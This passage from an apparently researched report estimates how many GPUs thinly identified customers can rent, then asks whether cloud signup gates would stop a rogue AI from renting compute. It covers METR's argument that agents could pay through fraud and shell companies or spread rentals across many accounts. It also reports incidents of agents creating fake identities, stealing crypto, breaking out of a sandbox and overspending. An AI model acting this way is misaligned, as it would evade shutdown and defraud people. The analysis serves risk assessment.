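A customer who has paid for several months can often get more while remaining thinly identified, but no provider publishes how much. An estimate therefore has to rest on judgement. At the low end, the neoclouds leave their limits unchanged and the hyperscalers still refuse, as Google did with miend despite a long billing history. The customer then has the same 90 GPUs as before. At the high end, the neoclouds triple their limits, the largest of the standard increases on Verda's request form, and each hyperscaler grants two eight-GPU machines:

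(3 × 90) + (3 × 16) = 318 GPUs

Doubling the neocloud limits and adding one machine at each hyperscaler gives about 200 GPUs, a good result for someone with no company behind them, but a very expensive one. Spheron listed the H100 at about $6.88 an hour on AWS and $12.29 on Azure, so one eight-GPU machine from each would cost about $110,000 for 30 days. The same number of H100s would cost about $52,000 at Nebius.

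The customer's record is unlikely to justify limits like these. Renting one H100 from Nebius for six months costs about $19,400 and shows the customer can pay $3,240 a month. A provider worried about unpaid bills has little reason to believe the same customer can pay $100,000. Most customers with a modest record would probably stay near the low end, perhaps with a first machine from a hyperscaler.

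AWS's Capacity Blocks are the exception. If AWS approved enough quota, a customer could reserve 512 H100s for a day for about $64,000, but there is no documented case of AWS approving that much quota for an individual.

### With a contract

Self-service quotas no longer limit a customer who signs a negotiated contract. At Nebius, for example, reserved GPUs don't count towards the quota. But only company accounts can get Nebius's discounts for long commitments, and they have to go through the sales team. Individuals can only pay as they go, by card.

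A known company can rent anything from a few dozen GPUs to tens of thousands, depending on the length of the contract and how much money the company has. SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into deals of under three months, three months to about three years, and four or five years. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. The longest deals go mainly to leading AI developers, which take 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity at a time, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 Nvidia GB300s.

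Runpod's savings plans mainly lower the price. A customer who pays upfront for three or six months gets a discount on one type of GPU. Runpod doesn't say that buying a plan raises the $80 cap.

Some startups can use a large cluster through a provider's support programme. When Miranda complained that Azure had refused GPU quota, Microsoft's moderator suggested a shared cluster that startups in the programme could request for short periods and pay for with credits. In January 2024 the cluster consisted of "500 NDmA100s", which could mean 500 A100s or 500 machines with eight A100s each. These startups weren't thinly identified either, because Microsoft had already admitted them to the programme.

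### When there are no GPUs to rent

When on-demand GPUs sold out in early 2026, a new customer at Nebius or Runpod could have had plenty of quota and still found nothing to rent. By March, according to SemiAnalysis, it had become nearly impossible to find H100s, H200s or B200s to rent for any length of time.

The shortage affected clusters of about the size in the Nebius example. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out, and most said no GPUs of this generation were about to come off contract. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting single machines. Customers were also competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s as AWS spot instances, which are normally cheaper. By comparison, AWS's August price for reserving a 72-GPU B200 system was about $10.58 an hour per GPU.

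Paying more or signing a contract didn't always help. Providers expected to deliver new clusters of Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, in June or July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due before August or September. A company that started looking in late March could have waited about five months. On-demand customers usually have no queue to join, so they can only keep trying.

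SemiAnalysis sells data on rental prices and helps arrange deals, so it benefits from interest in a tight market. Its account combines a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers with anecdotes from its own searches. The account is good evidence that large clusters were scarce, but weaker evidence that someone who wanted one GPU for an evening couldn't find one.

Such shortages are more likely because providers usually keep on-demand GPU prices fixed for long periods. When demand rises, the GPUs run out before the price changes. A listed price is therefore no evidence that the provider has GPUs to rent. Even the availability figures Nebius shows its customers don't guarantee that a machine will still be available a moment later.

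Supply remained unsettled for the rest of the year. On Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, the H100 reached $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, as 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were reportedly turning to older ones. But the price had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within those 30 days, a wide swing for a chip four years on the market. By late November, The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rents.

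Whether quota or supply is the tighter limit depends on the provider. A new AWS customer can't rent an on-demand GPU even when many are idle, because the quota is zero. At Nebius, supply was probably the tighter limit in the spring, since its quotas in May still allowed a new customer 64 GPUs in Finland when the market had little left to rent. If the excess GPU supply reported in November lasts, the quota or the customer's payment card will usually be the limit again.

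In a month like March 2026, a customer who hasn't passed a review could realistically expect to get between zero and eight GPUs. A persistent customer might get one eight-GPU machine when another customer released it, but couldn't count on it. This estimate is also a judgement, since nobody has published a test of how often new customers succeed.

### The range

| Situation | High-end GPUs at once | Usual limit |
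|---|---|---|
| No review, severe shortage | 0 to 8 | Free machines |
| No review, machines available | 18 to 90 | The customer's money |
| Several months of paid bills, machines available | 90 to about 320 | Money, then the provider's approval |
| Negotiated contract | Dozens to tens of thousands | Money and delivery times |

Resold capacity, stolen accounts and buyers with several accounts make per-account limits a poor ceiling on what one buyer can reach in total.

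The main uncertainty is Nebius's current default quota, which accounts for 72 of the 90 GPUs available without a review. If Nebius has cut its defaults in Finland and Paris to zero since May, as it did earlier in Kansas City, only Runpod's 18 would remain, and the low end of the range for customers with a payment record would also fall.

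## Would these gates hinder an AI system that tried to rent compute?

The gates would hinder an AI system acting without human help, because payment cards, identity documents and contracts nearly all lead back to a bank or a person. They would hinder it little if a person or company held the account, since providers don't routinely check whether the user of an open account is human. Nobody seems to have documented an AI system renting GPUs to run itself without permission, so the evidence consists of arguments, skill tests and incidents that partly resemble such a case.

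### Why hardware matters

A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until a computer runs it. As long as every copy runs on the developer's machines, the developer can switch the model off. The newsletter Hyperdimensional made this point about a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents went rogue on the public internet. OpenAI could still have shut them down, because their weights stayed on its hardware and the agents didn't copy them or try to get other computing power.

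An AI system that copied its weights elsewhere would need hardware to run on, which it might try to rent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can get and keep the resources they need to run independently of humans, and can evade shutdown.

Many agents can copy themselves without a GPU because they are ordinary programs that send requests to a model running on its developer's machines. A copy of such a program can fit on a small server, which a new AWS account can start within its default quota of 5 vCPUs. The model's developer can still stop the copy by cutting off its access to the model.

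An agent that brings its own weights needs far more. A machine with eight H200s can hold a trillion-parameter model, and at Nebius's November price it costs:

$43.20 × 720 hours ≈ $31,100 for 30 days

Every copy would have to obtain that much money each month. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which describes how an agent might support itself, also requires expected revenue to cover running costs, and the agent can pay for a new copy only once it has saved enough.

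### METR's argument about identity checks

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of rogue replication, which Longterm Wiki summarises and partly reproduces. METR had initially expected a lack of income and the difficulty of getting many GPUs without legal standing to hold rogue AI agents back, but it came to doubt both obstacles. It argued that even fairly weak agents could earn a lot from fraud. For example, 5% of the market in business email compromise, where criminals trick companies into sending them money, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR also thought illicit agents could buy hardware at retail or sign contracts through shell companies. It found no decisive barrier to their multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers.

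Fraud on that scale could pay for a very large rental. The wiki's summary gives more than 10,000 H100s, or their equivalent, as a dangerous scale. At the mid-October price of actual neocloud deals, $2.74 an hour, they would cost:

10,000 × $2.74 × 8,760 hours ≈ $240 million a year

However, 10,000 H100s is more than a hundred times what one honest newcomer can rent without a review. To get that many, an AI system would have to negotiate contracts, which give the provider reason to examine the buyer's finances, or spread its rentals over many accounts. Each extra account gives a fraud team another chance to notice something, and if accounts share a source of money, finding one can lead the team to others. But a provider has little commercial reason to investigate who controls a customer that pays its bills, and METR's argument holds even if only a few of the possible routes stay open.

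Governments could respond by requiring checks on anyone who rents even one eight-GPU machine. This might be easier than stopping the fraud that pays for the rental. But universities and startups rent the same machines for ordinary work, so the checks would fall mostly on them, and a shell company might still pass.

According to the wiki's summary, METR also thought that authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden clusters run by capable agents. Rented GPUs are less of a worry because the provider knows where they are and can switch them off within minutes once it suspects something. Renting may be easier than buying at the start, but it leaves the system dependent on the provider.

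METR's researchers disagreed about whether barely capable agents would reach a dangerous scale. In late 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged rogue replication very unlikely over the following six months. METR expected that operating while fraud-prevention teams and law enforcement were looking for them would take much more reliability than agents had shown. Agents that could complete hour-long programming tasks were still making catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the evaluation before publication.

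That judgement is compatible with the 2024 argument. METR didn't expect identity checks to stop a capable agent, but it considered fraud prevention a serious obstacle for the agents of late 2025. Its forecast ran only to about April 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

### What the tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of tests that measure the skills an AI system would need to replicate. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two unnamed frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

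Those scores are more than a year old, and today's models would presumably do better, though the same stages may still be the hardest. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the five best models were strongest at obtaining computing power and money. They struggled more with copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it. Cloud providers' gates therefore apply at the stage where the models did best.

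The overall figure combines two different skills, so it would hide the difference if a model were good at renting machines but poor at passing know-your-customer checks. Someone with an account and money can rent a machine mostly by following the provider's documentation. A know-your-customer check requires evidence about a real person, which a model can't truthfully provide about itself.

The Institute describes the tasks as simplified versions of real ones. It says that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

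A real attempt would also require several successes in a row. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system had a 60% chance at each of four stages:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%

If the AI system could try ten times, and a failure neither alerted anyone nor used up its money, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 75%. A provider does much more to stop the system by recognising further attempts from the same source, or by warning other providers, than by only rejecting a suspicious signup, which leaves the system free to try again.

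### Evidence from 2026

Most of the 2026 evidence is about related skills rather than renting compute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests of whether agents copy themselves across machines. In one, the agent had to spread a workload over several machines, and in another, an automated process kept shutting down the agent's services. These tests concern what happens after a system has access to hardware.

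In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity testing. This general rating provides little evidence about whether the models could pass a cloud provider's checks.

One of the incidents bears more directly on identity. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Without being instructed to deceive anyone, it created several fake online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

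The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had also misconfigured some of the tasks, which made them seem impossible by permitted means. The incident doesn't show how often agents would behave like this elsewhere, but it does show that a name and an email address are weak evidence of a real customer, and that an alert human can catch what an automated signup might miss.

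One agent left accounts behind with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. Checking who opens an account therefore doesn't reveal who uses it later.

An AI system may also get computing power without becoming a customer. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on the cloud platform Modal and launched a wider attack from there, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026). Signup checks don't stop an intruder from using machines that someone else has already rented.

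### What each gate tests for

**Payment checks** test whether a customer has money. An AI system can have money, but it can't easily have a bank account because it isn't a person the bank can identify. *Self-Sovereign Agent* concludes that self-supporting agents would depend on services that accept cryptocurrency or other digital payments. A card requirement is therefore a stronger barrier to an AI system acting alone than to a human newcomer.

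But a payment check doesn't reliably establish who owns the money. The Tom's Hardware article *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that an agent in a test took someone else's funds to pay a transaction fee its task required. A cloud provider that receives a valid cryptocurrency payment may be unable to tell whether the funds were stolen.

In **quota reviews**, providers check for account history and, sometimes, a plausible purpose. An AI system could in principle have both. Language models can easily write convincing project descriptions, so an unverified statement of purpose is hardly an obstacle. Building a history takes months of paid use, during which the system has to keep earning money and avoid notice. A zero quota at a hyperscaler therefore slows an AI system as it slows a student, but either could avoid most of the wait by using a neocloud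 that grants GPUs at signup.

**Document checks and contracts** require the customer to be a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that the law can hold responsible. An AI system has no passport and, under ordinary law, can't sign a contract as a party, so it needs a human or a company to act as the customer if it is to pass these checks honestly.

A company check usually leads to humans too. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), before a bank lends to a small company, it looks the company up in the state register, identifies its managers and contacts them to confirm that the applicant has authority. The bank relies on there being someone to contact. A cloud provider that checks only whether the company exists doesn't contact its managers.

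| Gate | What it tests for | Does an AI system lack it by nature? | How it could come by it in ordinary business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment check | Money, often with a bank behind it | Only the bank account | A user or employer provides a budget |
| Quota review | Account history, sometimes a purpose | No | It works through an account with a record |
| Document check | An identified person or company | Yes | A human or company is the customer |
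| Contract | A legal entity and an authorised signatory | Yes | A company signs and uses the system |

### When a person or company is the customer

An AI system can get past every gate in the table by having a person rent the compute for it. That person might knowingly help the system run outside its developer's control, perhaps for a share of its income, or might believe the work is for an ordinary client. Either way, the name, card and documents are real, and the provider usually can't inspect what runs on the machines.

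A document check wouldn't prevent a customer from renting compute on a client's behalf, but it would give the provider and investigators someone to question. Asking about purpose and ownership helps more, because the customer then has to lie to hide the arrangement, or discovers how little they know about the client.

Authorised agents make the problem harder because they make it normal for software to buy things. Amazon launched AgentCore Payments in May 2026. According to the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz (2026), developers connect a digital wallet and set a spending limit for each session, and their agents then pay without asking. Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* describes standards for purchases by agents as an industry project that is still in development.

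At least one seller, the GPU network io.net, offers GPUs to AI agents. In its press release *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), io.net says agents can start clusters without human intervention and advertises that customers need no enterprise contract. These are marketing claims. Self-service clouds already let a customer's software rent machines through a programming interface, but io.net treats the agent as the intended buyer.

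Authorised agents have already bought more than their users wanted. In *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services He Never Asked*, Smith (2026) describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent did so, but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested.

A costlier case shows whose record the provider relies on. In May 2026 an agent with the job of scanning a hobbyists' network started five large AWS machines and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*. The machines had no GPUs, but they had 48 vCPUs each:

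5 × 48 = 240 vCPUs

That is far above a new account's default of 5, so AWS must have trusted the operator's account enough to give it a much higher quota, either earlier or that day. The agent could rent what it did because of that quota.

The operator had set no cost ceiling and required no human approval. AWS later cut the bill by about 71%, to $1,894, so providers have a financial reason to limit what agents can spend. Runpod's default cap of $80 an hour would have limited spending to $1,920 a day. Such limits protect the person who pays and would also slow a system misusing that person's account, but they wouldn't stop a customer who deliberately sets a high limit.

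As more customers have software agents buy for them, a provider can learn less from seeing that software placed an order. Microsoft's signup check for bots doesn't rule out an authorised agent, because a real person holds the account. Blocking every order placed by software would turn away legitimate customers, so a provider has to ask who is responsible for the agent.

Two proposals would use registration to address this problem. One of them, *How to Count AIs*, argues that the checks banks use to verify companies can't be applied unchanged to AI agents. Under its scheme, agents would do business through a legal entity called an A-corp and prove their identity with a cryptographic credential, much as websites prove theirs to browsers. The paper estimates that each check would take about 100 to 300 milliseconds, fast enough not to delay an automated purchase.

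*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would require every copy of an agent to be registered from the moment it is created. It would cap what an agent can spend on computing for its copies and could make a responsible legal person liable for unregistered ones. Registered agents could also have a duty to report any unregistered agent they encounter.

Both schemes would help providers tell authorised agents from others, but a system acting without permission has no reason to register. The schemes would restrict its access to GPUs only if providers refused unregistered agents and could recognise one that posed as a human customer. Recognising one would be difficult for a cloud that requires only an email address and a working payment method.
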